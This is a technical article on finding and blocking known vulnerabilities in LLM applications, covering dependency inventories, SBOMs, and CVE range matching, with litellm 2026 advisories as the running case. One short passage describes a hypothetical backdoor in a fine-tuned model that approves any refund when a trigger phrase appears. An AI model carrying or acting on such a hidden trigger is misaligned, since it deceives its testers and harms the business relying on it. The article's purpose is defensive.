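# Scanning for and Blocking Known Vulnerabilities in LLM Applications and Third-Party Models

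## What an LLM application depends on and what scanning looks for

A large language model (LLM) application is a program that sends text to a language model and uses the text it returns, such as a customer-support chatbot or a coding assistant. Its developers usually write only a small part of what runs. The rest comes from open-source packages, container images, downloaded model files and services hosted by other companies. Any of these may have a publicly known security flaw, with an identifier, a description and often a fix. Scanning means checking which of these flaws affect the application, and blocking means stopping a build, an installation or a model load when one does.

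Scanning for known vulnerabilities and blocking them are both older than language models. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, put the use of components with known vulnerabilities on its list of top web risks in 2013. LLM applications have the same problem in more layers, and a few of those layers have no public vulnerability records to scan against.

### Dependencies, lockfiles and public records

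A dependency is software or a model that an application uses but its own team did not write. Dependencies can have their own dependencies, which are called transitive dependencies of the application. In the worked example in the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification*, a project requires a package named cattrs, which in turn requires one named attrs. The project's developers never requested attrs and may not have heard of it, but it runs inside their program.

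Chains of dependencies can get long. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 LLM applications from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and programs built on them. They started with the libraries each application named and traced their dependencies until they reached packages that had none. The applications named 6,089 library versions directly, and the tracing found another 2,773. The most common chain length was seven links, and the longest chain had fifteen.

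The packages an installer fetches can also change from one day to the next, because developers tend to specify a range of acceptable versions and the installer picks a recent one that fits. One example is litellm, BerriAI's gateway package for routing requests to language models. The dependency file for version 1.82.6 lists twelve required packages, none with an exact version, and accepts any version of two of them, tokenizers and click. Running litellm as a server adds 25 more packages, nearly all with ranges. A team that writes "litellm==1.82.6" in its own requirements therefore fixes the version of litellm but not the versions of the packages it requires.

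A lockfile closes that gap by recording the exact version of every package to install, often with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Python's standard lockfile format requires hashes for the package files it lists, and the installer checks each download against them. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the team locked, but not that the file was harmless when they locked it. Lockfiles also help scanners. When GitHub reads a project's files, it finds only the transitive dependencies listed in a manifest or lockfile and misses those that the build process works out later.

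The other side of the comparison is the public records. An international programme maintains CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of identifiers for vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *Terminology* page marks "CVE" on its own as ambiguous, because people use it for the programme, the list and a single entry. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* entry explains that in ordinary speech "a CVE" means a security flaw with one of these identifiers.

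An advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability that gives the affected versions and, if there is one, the earliest fixed version. For CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in litellm, Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* gives the affected versions as 1.81.16 through 1.83.6 and the fixed version as 1.83.7. This is enough for a program to check whether an installed version is affected. Version 1.82.6, for example, falls inside the range, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-391* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, also lists that version explicitly.

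The flaw is an SQL injection, a long-familiar type of vulnerability. The litellm server checks a key on each incoming request, and the affected versions inserted that key directly into the text of a database query. Someone with no account could send a "key" that the database would run as part of the query, then read the stored data and perhaps alter it. The database holds credentials for the services behind the server. The US cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May 2026, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

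Software composition analysis (SCA) lists an application's third-party components and checks them against records of known vulnerabilities. OWASP describes its own free tool, Dependency-Check, in almost those terms. SCA is essentially a lookup by name and version, and does not search a package's code for new bugs.

Under OWASP's *Software Component Verification Standard*, a vulnerability is known once it appears in any public source, including a defect tracker or a commit log. Scanning requires a narrower definition: a known vulnerability is a flaw with a record that names the component and its versions. Without that record, a scanner has nothing to match, even if developers are openly discussing the bug.

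### The layers, in one chatbot

The running example is an invented support chatbot for an online shop. When a customer types a question, the shop's own code looks up relevant help articles, builds a prompt from them and passes it to litellm, pinned at version 1.82.6. Here litellm runs as a gateway, a server that accepts requests in one format and routes them to whichever model should answer. Normally it routes them to vLLM, an inference server, which loads a model onto graphics processors (GPUs) and generates the replies.

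The model is an open one that a stranger fine-tuned (trained further) on customer-service conversations and uploaded to Hugging Face. The shop downloaded it as a pickle file, a Python format that can run code when loaded. When vLLM fails, litellm sends the question to a hosted model, which another company runs on its own machines and sells access to through an API. This setup is ordinary. vLLM's documentation includes a guide to calling its server through litellm, with one command that installs both, and LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* page shows that the fallback takes one line of configuration.

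The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry group, sorts everything an AI system relies on into data, models, applications and infrastructure. Finer categories are more useful for scanning, because each layer contains different evidence to look for.

The application depends first on the shop's own code. Matching against known vulnerabilities finds little there, because nobody publishes advisories for a private codebase. Bugs in this code can be serious. Ma and colleagues describe a user who opened a new account on a public chat application and found four conversations belonging to other people. Finding such bugs takes testing and code review.

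Many applications put an orchestration library, such as LangChain, between their own code and the model. These libraries handle prompts, document lookups and calls to outside tools, and they have long dependency lists. An application can therefore include a gateway that its developers didn't choose. When attackers tampered with the litellm gateway package in March 2026, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that agent frameworks and orchestration tools might have installed the package as an unpinned transitive dependency.

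Gateways deserve attention because they hold the keys to everything behind them. According to the *LiteLLM* page on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, the litellm gateway gives access to more than 100 models and manages keys and spending for whole organisations. pepy.tech's *litellm* page lists about 114 million downloads in the 30 days to early December 2026. Some of those downloads come from automated builds, so the figure measures installations rather than teams, but a flaw in this package would still reach many places.

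The software below the gateway is harder to inspect. An older edition of vLLM's manual describes vLLM as a Python library that also contains pre-compiled binaries in C++ and CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on GPUs. Installing vLLM also installs PyTorch, the framework that does the model's arithmetic, and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. All of this is typically in a container image, a packaged file system with its own operating-system libraries. Those libraries have their own CVEs, which a scan of only the chatbot's Python requirements will miss.

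A model can depend on other models, just as a software package can depend on other packages. Ma and colleagues studied 3,859 applications and found that 42.8% of the models they used directly were fine-tuned from another model. One fine-tuning chain was 40 deep. Only 308 of the applications listed the datasets they relied on. A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model can probably name the model it came from, but is much less likely to know what text it was trained on.

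The shop has almost nothing to list for the hosted API, because it cannot inspect the software on the provider's servers. The only related software in its own environment may be a client package. Some applications don't use one, so two applications can use the same hosted model and have different dependencies. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python client for the model company Mistral. LiteLLM (2026) reported that its own package was unaffected because it calls Mistral's API directly over the web without importing the client.

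### Four problems that people run together

"We have a vulnerable dependency" can refer to several different problems, and matching dependencies against vulnerability records helps with only some of them. In the spring of 2026, litellm alone had real cases of three of these problems.

SCA was built to find accidental flaws that have a public record. CVE-2026-42208 is one such flaw, public since 24 April 2026, the disclosure date in Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting litellm package* (2026). A scan of the chatbot today against a current database should flag litellm 1.82.6 and list the version that fixes it.

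In March 2026 the same bug, in the same file, was an accidental flaw that nobody had published, so matching against published records could not have found it. The maintainers had not found it either. Late that month *Security Townhall Updates*, by two LiteLLM executives (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), reported that, based on the investigation so far, nobody could attack the server without logging in. The April advisory described such an attack. A clean scan therefore means only that no record matched on the day of the scan, not that the software has no flaws. Routine upgrades give some protection in the meantime. LiteLLM shipped the fix before it published the advisory, so a team that happened to upgrade in between was safe before it knew of any danger. OWASP's standard makes the same general point about keeping components current.

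A malicious release is a package version published with harmful code in it. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded litellm 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, probably with stolen publishing credentials. The added code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a server outside LiteLLM's control. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. Matching can catch a release like this only once someone has recorded it. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) has a publication time of 11:15 UTC that day, but the earliest import it lists came at 22:11, nearly eleven hours after the quarantine. A scanner relying on that record alone could have helped find machines that had already installed the package, but it would not have prevented the installation.

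The remedy also differs. An advisory for an accidental flaw normally points to a fixed version, but GitHub's malware alerts don't, because the only safe course is to stop using the package. Removing the package is not enough on its own, so LiteLLM told anyone who had run the two versions to replace every password and key on the affected machine.

A careful team could have ended up with the chatbot's pin by following LiteLLM's advice in March and not updating afterwards. LiteLLM advised users to stay on "a known safe version such as v1.82.6 or earlier". It had marked 1.82.6 clean after comparing the published file with the source code and looking for signs of the attack. The version was free of the attackers' code, but it contained the SQL injection vulnerability. The comparison could not have revealed that bug, because it was in the genuine source code.

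A model-level flaw is a weakness in what a model has learned to do. The Coalition for Secure AI describes how a few crafted training examples can plant a backdoor that stays inactive until a particular condition triggers it. Suppose the stranger who fine-tuned the chatbot's model trained it to approve any refund when a message contains an odd phrase. The model would behave well in every test without that phrase. Patching all the packages around the model would not remove the backdoor, because it is in the weights.

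Matching cannot detect a model's learned response to a phrase. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) page defines a vulnerability as a weakness in computational logic, such as code, and treats a coding change as the expected fix, but a learned response is spread across the model's weights. Ma and colleagues found no standard public database of risks in models and datasets, so they searched user discussions. Only 8.9% of the posts their keywords turned up, across applications, models and datasets, described a real problem.

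A backdoor is different from harmful code in a pickle file, though the two are easy to confuse. Harmful code in the chatbot's pickle file would run as soon as a program loaded the file, before the model had answered anything. That is much closer to a malicious release, and a file scanner has some chance of spotting it. Converting the file to a format that cannot hold code would remove the harmful code but not a backdoor the model had learned.

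### The order of work

The team first lists every component of the chatbot, ideally in a software bill of materials (SBOM, a machine-readable inventory) or an AI-BOM, which adds models and datasets. It then matches the list against vulnerability records and finds CVE-2026-42208. Next, it judges whether the match matters, with help from CVSS, a severity score on which this flaw gets 9.8 out of 10, and EPSS, an estimate of how likely exploitation is in the next 30 days. If the match matters, a gate (an automatic check that can stop a build or deployment) blocks the next release that still contains version 1.82.6. The team fixes the flaw by upgrading to 1.83.7 or later. If it cannot upgrade at once, it can turn off the server's error logging, which, according to OSV, stops attackers from reaching the faulty query. The team has to repeat the matching even when the chatbot has not changed, because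 new records keep appearing for old versions.

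## Listing every component: packages, containers and models

A scanner can only check the components on its list. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, calls for an SBOM complete enough for recipients to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them if the vulnerable component is not listed. That conclusion is safe only if the list covers everything, including transitive dependencies. A team can get close to this for ordinary packages, but models and copied code are harder to list completely.

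### Requirements files and lockfiles

The simplest way to build a list is to read the files where developers declare dependencies. Suppose the chatbot's requirements file contains the line `litellm[proxy]`, where "proxy" adds the extra packages that the gateway server uses. The line names no version, so a scanner can either skip the package or assume the newest version. Assuming the newest version would miss CVE-2026-42208, because the newest litellm has the fix but the shop's server is still running 1.82.6.

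If the line is `litellm[proxy]==1.82.6`, the scanner can identify the vulnerable version, but it still has no entries for the 37 or more packages that come with it.

Some scanners fill the gap by resolving the dependencies, much as an installer does. They look up what litellm 1.82.6 requires, pick a version of each package that satisfies all the stated ranges, and repeat until no new packages appear. The result lists the versions an installer would choose today. The shop's server may have installed different versions in March, and the requirements file would not show the difference.

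An SBOM tool that reads a lockfile doesn't have to guess which packages and versions a project uses. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) compared the lists that two popular free tools, Syft and Trivy, produced from lockfiles for 2,414 open-source repositories in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. The package names and versions matched completely. Earlier studies had mostly given SBOM tools the developers' own requirements files, and had found that different tools produced different lists for the same project.

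The tools' 100% accuracy shows only that they copied the lockfile faithfully, because the researchers also used the lockfile as the correct answer. It doesn't show that the lockfile matched what any server was running. The researchers also left out npm, JavaScript's main package manager, because the versions of Syft and Trivy they tried produced empty SBOMs from its lockfile. Scanning an empty SBOM produces no findings, so it is worth checking the number of components before trusting a clean result.

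Python projects often have no lockfile. Only 23 of the 243 Python repositories in the sample had one alongside the project file. Zhou and colleagues tried to generate lockfiles automatically for the other 220 and succeeded with 42 (19.1%), compared with 96.4% for Rust. They used only Poetry, although the projects often relied on other build systems, so a team working on its own project should do better. But a lockfile generated now for an old deployment, like any other dependency resolution run now, lists the versions chosen today, which may differ from those deployed.

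### Installed environments and container images

Another approach is to inspect what is installed on the machine. When pip, Python's standard installer, installs a package, it leaves a directory of metadata with the package's name and version. A scanner that reads these directories on the chatbot's server will find litellm 1.82.6 and the installed versions of its transitive dependencies, whatever the requirements file contains.

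This method depends on the metadata, so it misses whatever has none. A Python package can contain compiled libraries that the scanner may not list separately. For instance, vLLM's C++ and CUDA binaries may appear only as "vllm". A source file that a developer pasted into the project does not appear on the list.

Scanning the container image adds the operating system's packages to the list. An image is a stack of layers, each an archive of the files that one build step added, changed or deleted. The scanner unpacks the layers, reassembles the file system and reads the operating system's package database and Python's package metadata. A tool can list only the components present in the running container or everything in the image, and the two lists may differ because a file that a later layer deletes is still stored in the earlier one.

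The image also doesn't include anything added after it is built. If the chatbot's vLLM server downloads its model at startup, the scanner won't find the model in the image. The Nvidia driver is usually on the host machine, so it isn't in the image either.

Because the timing matters, CISA now asks for each SBOM to state whether its author made it before, during or after the build, and for a new SBOM with every release. For the chatbot, it makes sense to scan the lockfile whenever the code changes and the image before each deployment, then compare the two. If the image contains a Python package that the lockfile doesn't, somebody should find out how it got there.

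### The formats, and their fields for models

The two SBOM formats in wide use are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both record each component's name, version, hash and licence, along with an identifier that other programs can look up. For packages this is often a package URL, a string such as `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.6` that gives the registry, name and version.

The same component can appear under different names in different SBOMs, and the vulnerabilities a scanner finds can depend on the name, as Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) point out in *Vexed by VEX tools*. However, they didn't find SBOM quality to be a major cause of the disagreements between the container scanners they tested. Much of the disagreement arises later, when a scanner looks the components up in its databases.

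Both formats now cover models and datasets. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes one component type for machine-learning models and another for data. A model's entry can list its "ancestors" (the models it came from) and include a model card with its task, architecture, training datasets, performance and limitations. These fields are part of CycloneDX 1.7, which became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

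The SPDX specification has nine profiles, and only the core profile is mandatory, so a valid SPDX file need not describe a model. The AI profile is meant to cover a model's architecture, training and runtime requirements, and the dataset profile is meant to cover where data came from and how it was processed. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile require each AI package to have both a declared licence and a concluded one, which is the SBOM author's judgement of what applies. Fields for the type of model and its limitations are optional, according to *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*.

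For a security team, the more useful checklist comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' national cybersecurity agencies. The checklist sets out minimum elements for AI systems, including a model's identifier, version, producer, hash and lineage, such as the base model it was fine-tuned from. The guidance is voluntary and supplements an ordinary SBOM.

### An entry for the chatbot's model

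A CycloneDX entry can include a hash, but whoever writes it may leave the hash out. The example in CycloneDX's guide, a text-to-speech model, has a version number ("2.0") and a base model but no hash, so a team could not use it to check which file it had. A short CycloneDX entry for the chatbot's fine-tuned model, with the security details filled in, might look like this (the names and hashes are invented):

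```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "group": "example-user",
  "name": "shop-support-7b",
  "version": "9b2e41c7d05f86a3e1784cb92d60f5a8137ce4d9",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-user/shop-support-7b@9b2e41c7d05f86a3e1784cb92d60f5a8137ce4d9",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "group": "example-lab",
        "name": "open-base-7b",
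        "version": "unknown"
      }
    ]
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "file",
      "name": "pytorch_model.bin",
      "hashes": [
        {
          "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "5e0d7c1a93b64f28a7c2e9150b8df34671ea5c09d42f8b6316c7a0fe38952bd4"
        }
      ],
      "properties": [
        { "name": "shop:format", "value": "pickle" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The long version string is a commit, which identifies one exact state of the uploader's repository on Hugging Face. The model's name alone is not enough, because the uploader can replace the files behind it. The team computes the SHA-256 hash from the file its server loads. A model with several weight files needs a hash for each. A custom property records the format, pickle.

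In this example, the uploader's page names the base model but not its revision, so the entry lists the revision as "unknown". CISA advises authors to mark missing information this way and to distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding. The entry lists no datasets because the uploader named none. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest of training data with versions, origins, checksums and any processing steps, but only the person who trained the model could write it.

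Scanners have no database to match this entry against, but it is useful when a warning comes from another source. If researchers report that an upload contains harmful code, the shop can search its inventory for the file's hash and find out in minutes whether it ever deployed that file.

### How models and datasets nest

LLMSCBench, a dataset that Ma and colleagues built from 3,859 Hugging Face applications, also covers 109,211 models, 2,474 datasets and 8,862 libraries. Requirements files made the libraries fairly easy to identify, but the models were harder because only 2,008 of the applications linked to the ones they used.

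Those links led to 2,975 models. The other 106,236 came from a crawler that followed fine-tuning links back to the models each one came from and forward to the models other people made from it. An application does not depend on later versions that others make of its model, so the total measures the size of the model families rather than the number of models these applications rely on. Long fine-tuning chains are rare, and most families have no more than two generations.

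Ma and colleagues traced 98,436 of the models, or 90.1%, to 161 base models. If a serious problem were found in one of those base models, hundreds or thousands of derived models might need checking. A team that had recorded its base models would know whether it needed to check its own.

Few applications name their datasets, so Ma and colleagues had a language model read the descriptions of applications and models, then checked its answers by hand. This raised the number of identified datasets to 2,406, and tracing their origins added another 68. No dataset chain they found had more than two levels. The real chains may well be longer, because visibility into datasets is still limited, which they attribute mainly to poor documentation.

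### Hidden links and renamed packages

A list can include the right packages but misrepresent how they fit together. In *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026) tested two such cases in Java.

One is a dependency that the code uses but the declarations omit. This can also happen in Python. If the shop's own code imports click, which is installed only because litellm requires it, the requirements file doesn't show that the shop uses click directly.

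For the test, the researchers wrote four small applications. Each declared a library called lib1, which depended on an old version of log4j-core, a logging package with a known vulnerability. Three of the applications also used log4j-core directly without declaring it. The first named the vulnerable class in its code, the second reached it through an interface, and the third looked it up from a text string while running. The fourth application never reached the vulnerable class.

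Three scanners, Grype, Trivy and CVE-Bin-Tool, flagged the vulnerability in all four applications. The package was already on the list through lib1, so the undeclared link did not hide it. The undeclared link mattered once the researchers supplied a machine-readable notice, called a VEX statement, that lib1 was not affected. They intended this to clear only the application that never reached the class. Trivy cleared all four, including the three with a path to the vulnerable code, while the other two scanners cleared none.

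Rasheed and colleagues also built a prototype that reads compiled Java code and adds missing links to an SBOM. It found the link in the application that named the class directly, but by design it could not find links made through an interface or a text string.

The other case is a package copied and republished under a new name. The test application used a renamed copy of log4j-api, which the study lists as affected by two vulnerabilities from 2021. The researchers described it in two CycloneDX and two SPDX SBOM files. In each format, one file recorded that the package was a variant of the original and the other did not.

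| Scanner | CycloneDX | CycloneDX with variant recorded | SPDX | SPDX with variant recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | missed | missed | missed | found |
| Grype | missed | missed | missed | found |
| OSV-Scanner | missed | missed | missed | found |
| CVE-Bin-Tool | missed | missed | missed | missed |

The test covered one renamed package, and Rasheed and colleagues present it as evidence of inconsistent support, not as proof that the three scanners handle the SPDX field correctly. It is still a reason for caution about the chatbot's AI-BOM, which lists the base model in CycloneDX's "pedigree" section, where these scanners failed to use the variant information. The study did not test the "ancestors" field, so a team should check that its scanner reads that field before relying on it.

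Renamed copies are common in Java. Rasheed and colleagues cite earlier work that found 419 vulnerable variants of one version of org.json, a small data-handling library. They expect the practice to grow because AI coding tools tend to write code inline where a human developer might add a dependency.

### Copied code: the case of ShadowMQ

Copying a few files is harder to detect than republishing a package, because it leaves no package to list. The clearest example in LLM software is a set of flaws in vLLM and other inference servers. The security company Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, and The Hacker News covered it in *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (November 2025).

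The affected servers pass messages between processes with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle. If the server doesn't check who is sending, an attacker who can reach the socket can send a message that runs code on the machine. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes finding this flaw first in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server.

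Oligo attributes the spread to code reuse. Its most direct evidence is from SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its server. For Meta's and Nvidia's servers, the disclosure shows nearly identical code patterns but does not trace a particular file from one to the other.

Suppose the shop had run its model with SGLang instead of vLLM. When vLLM's flaw became public in May 2025 as CVE-2025-30165, the record named vLLM. A scanner would have found no match for SGLang on the shop's list, although the server was running the same unsafe logic. Listing the messaging library would not have helped either, because the error was in how vLLM and SGLang used it.

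Each project needed its own record and fix. Meta patched its server in October 2024, but Modular didn't patch its server until June 2025. When Oligo Security published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. Oligo uses the term "shadow vulnerabilities" for known problems like these that persist without a CVE.

CISA's 2026 guidance treats copied code as effectively a dependency and suggests that an SBOM's author list it as though it were a local fork (a separately maintained copy) of the original project. An entry like that in SGLang's SBOM would have given users a reason to check SGLang when the vLLM advisory came out. The entry has to come from someone who knows about the copying, usually a maintainer. Users could discover the copying only by reading the source, and few teams do that for everything they install.

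## Matching components to vulnerability records

Once the chatbot's inventory has an entry for litellm 1.82.6, a scanner can look up that name and version in a vulnerability database. There are several such databases, which copy records from each other, sometimes weeks late, and do not all name software the same way. Two scanners can therefore report different vulnerabilities from the same inventory.

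### From a discovery to a scanner

The SQL injection in litellm, CVE-2026-42208, was recorded in most of the main vulnerability databases. Tencent's YunDing Security Lab found the flaw, and LiteLLM received the report through its bug bounty programme. LiteLLM released a fix and then published an advisory on GitHub. GitHub reviewed the advisory and added it to the GitHub Advisory Database, which covers open-source packages.

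GitHub is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign CVE identifiers and publish their entries. It reserved the identifier for this flaw the day after the advisory came out and published the CVE entry almost two weeks later. NVD leaves out identifiers that are only reserved, so it had nothing on the flaw until then. The dates below come from OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory, from the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), and from OSV's copy of the Python entry.

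| Date in 2026 | Database | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub published the advisory with its version range |
| 25 April | CVE | GitHub reserved the identifier |
| 8 May | CVE and NVD | GitHub published the CVE entry, and NVD copied it 38 minutes later |
| 29 June | Python advisory database | Its maintainers published their own entry |

A scanner that reads GitHub's advisories could have flagged the chatbot two weeks before one that relies on NVD. A scanner that reads only the Python packaging community's advisory database would have been more than two months behind GitHub. The delay mattered because CISA listed the flaw as exploited the day NVD received it.

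OSV reduces these delays by copying records from many databases into one format. It has three entries for this flaw, under its GitHub, Python and CVE identifiers. The entries list each other's identifiers as aliases. A scanner that ignores the aliases can report the same flaw more than once.

CVE publication dates are not always reliable. In November 2026 MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program, acknowledged wrong publication times in 87% of its own recent records (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). MITRE blames an old system that it plans to retire in 2027. GitHub published the litellm entry, so the dates above should not have this error. But a team measuring how quickly its scanner picks up new CVEs should check who published each record.

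### Product names and package identifiers

NVD identifies software by CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), a naming scheme built from a vendor, a product and a version. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208*, the CPE name for litellm begins `cpe:2.3:a:litellm:litellm`, where "a" stands for application and the next two fields are the vendor and the product. But the CVE entry for the same flaw lists the vendor as BerriAI. A scanner using that entry to build its search would look for `berriai:litellm` and might find no match.

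*A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the mismatch is hard to avoid because people choose the official CPE names by hand. A scanner has to work out the official name from whatever metadata the package contains. It misses vulnerabilities if it matches too strictly, but may flag an unrelated program with the same name if it matches on the product name alone.

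A package URL needs no such guess, because the registry and package name are enough to produce `pkg:pypi/litellm`. GitHub and OSV both organise their records by the same two fields. This works only for software that comes through a package manager. For hardware, or a program that a team compiled from source, the scanner may have only a CPE name to match.

*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) describes the mapping between the two schemes as often ambiguous or incomplete. For the chatbot's Python packages, a scanner should match by package and use CPE only for those it can't match that way.

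### The range test

After finding the records for a package, the scanner has to decide which of them cover the installed version. The test is short:

```
for each record with the same registry and package name:
    skip it if its publisher has withdrawn it
    match if the record lists the installed version by name
    match if, for any of its ranges,
        first affected version <= installed version < fixed version
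```

A first affected version of 0 means that the range starts with the earliest release. A range with no fixed version has no upper end. For CVE-2026-42208, the first affected version is 1.81.16 and the fixed version is 1.83.7. Version 1.82.6 matches because its second number, 82, is between 81 and 83.

The comparison has to treat each part of the version as a whole number. LiteLLM recommended 1.83.10 as the upgrade for this flaw. A scanner that compares versions as plain text would flag that upgrade as vulnerable, because "1.83.10" sorts before "1.83.7" when the character 1 is compared with 7. The package URL standard does not prevent this mistake, because it treats a version as an opaque string and leaves the comparison to the tool.

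Errors can also occur at the upper end of the range. AhnLab's *LiteLLM Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-42208)* lists versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.7 as affected but recommends upgrading to 1.83.7 or later. A blocking rule that copied this range would also block 1.83.7, which contains the fix.

Tools that read the same advisory can give different results for pre-releases, such as a release candidate for 1.84.0. Mandl and colleagues note that some tools include pre-releases in an affected range, while others ignore them unless the advisory names them.

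A record's list of versions can also omit some that fall inside its range. OSV's lists for the SQL injection omit 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, the two malicious releases, probably because PyPI had removed them. If a machine were still running one of them, a scanner that applied the full test would report the SQL injection, but one that checked only the list would not.

### Four litellm advisories

The chatbot's litellm version needs testing against every litellm record, and the answers for four of the 2026 flaws are these:

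| Flaw | Affected versions in its CVE entry | Does 1.82.6 match? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | 1.81.16 to before 1.83.7 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-35030 | before 1.83.0 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-30623 | "n/a" | No, although it is affected |
| GHSA-4xpc-pv4p-pm3w | before 1.84.0 | Yes |

CVE-2026-35030 is a flaw in how the server recognises logged-in users. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-35030* (2026) gives only an upper limit for the affected versions, so every release before 1.83.0 matches. The range test cannot show whether the chatbot's settings expose the flaw.

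CVE-2026-30623 allows some users to run commands on the server. In the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), the fields for vendor, product and version all contain "n/a", so a scanner has nothing to compare. The free-text description mentions "LiteLLM 1.18.10", but OSV's list of litellm releases doesn't include that version. It does include 1.81.10, so whoever wrote the entry may have swapped two digits. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-30623* repeats 1.18.10 as the affected version.

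CISA added a severity score and a weakness type to the entry a day after publication, but did not add a package name or version range. Early the next month, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) still showed no data from NVD.

The maintainers' notice, by Dholakia and Jaffer, is more useful because it gives 1.83.7 as the first stable release with the fix, although it does not give the first affected version. GitLab's advisory database has a record for CVE-2026-42271, another command-injection flaw in litellm, that lists the affected versions as 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. A scanner with that record would flag 1.82.6 and direct the team to 1.83.7, which fixes both flaws. But a team that searched its scan results for CVE-2026-30623 could still wrongly conclude that it was safe.

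GHSA-4xpc-pv4p-pm3w is GitHub's identifier for a flaw that can give outsiders access to the server's management pages. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) covers the same flaw and lists every version before 1.84.0 as affected. Upgrading to 1.83.7 would fix the SQL injection but not this flaw, so the team has to upgrade to at least 1.84.0 to clear all four flaws.

LiteLLM's *Authentication Bypass via Host Header Injection* links to CVE-2026-48710, which is easy to mistake for litellm's own identifier but belongs to Starlette, the web framework underneath the litellm server. Both flaws arise because Starlette rebuilt the address of a request from a header that the sender controls. Litellm used that address to decide whether a page needed a login. OSV's *CVE-2026-48710* lists Starlette 1.0.1 as the fixed version. A team that upgrades litellm but keeps an older Starlette will clear the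 litellm match but not the Starlette one.

### Fixes in older release lines

Maintainers sometimes backport a fix, which means adding it to an older release line so that users can get it without the other changes in a newer version. So a version below a certain number isn't always vulnerable.

LiteLLM fixed the management-page flaw in 1.84.0, then made further changes to the same code in 1.84.3, 1.85.2, 1.86.2 and v1.83.10-stable.patch.3, a patched build of the older line. In its notice, LiteLLM recommends any of these four later releases for complete protection, but also lists every version before 1.84.0 as potentially affected. A rule that blocks everything below 1.84.0 would block the patched 1.83.10 build, even though it has the fix.

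A record can describe a backport with two ranges. Under LiteLLM's newer naming scheme the patched build would be 1.83.10.post3, and the ranges would be:

```
from 0        to before 1.83.10.post3
from 1.83.11  to before 1.84.0
```

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) has only one version range, from 0 up to but not including 1.84.0. Its list of PyPI releases includes 1.83.10 but no patched build of that version.

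Two ranges would help only if the scanner could identify the build. If the package metadata inside the patched container image gives the version as "1.83.10", comparing version numbers cannot distinguish it from the vulnerable release. Semantic versioning, a common numbering standard, treats text after a hyphen as marking a pre-release, so the old name, "1.83.10-stable.patch.3", would count as earlier than 1.83.10. Python's version rules do not accept that name. LiteLLM announced in its *v1.84.0* release notes that it is switching to Python's format, in which a patch named ".post1" sorts after the release it corrects.

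Companies that repackage software create a similar problem. In the entry for CVE-2026-35030, Red Hat identifies its repaired container images by build numbers such as 1777398576 and gives no litellm version. A scanner that finds litellm inside one of these images needs Red Hat's data to determine whether that copy is vulnerable. The same problem occurs very often with operating-system packages, and scanners usually solve it by reading the advisories of the Linux distribution that built the package.

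A team that confirms a false alarm of this kind should limit its exception to the exact image it checked. An exception for "litellm 1.83.10" would also hide the flaw in the unpatched release from PyPI.

### What NIST stopped adding

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs NVD. It used to try to "enrich" every CVE by adding CPE names, a severity score and a weakness type, but stopped doing so on 15 April 2026. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025.

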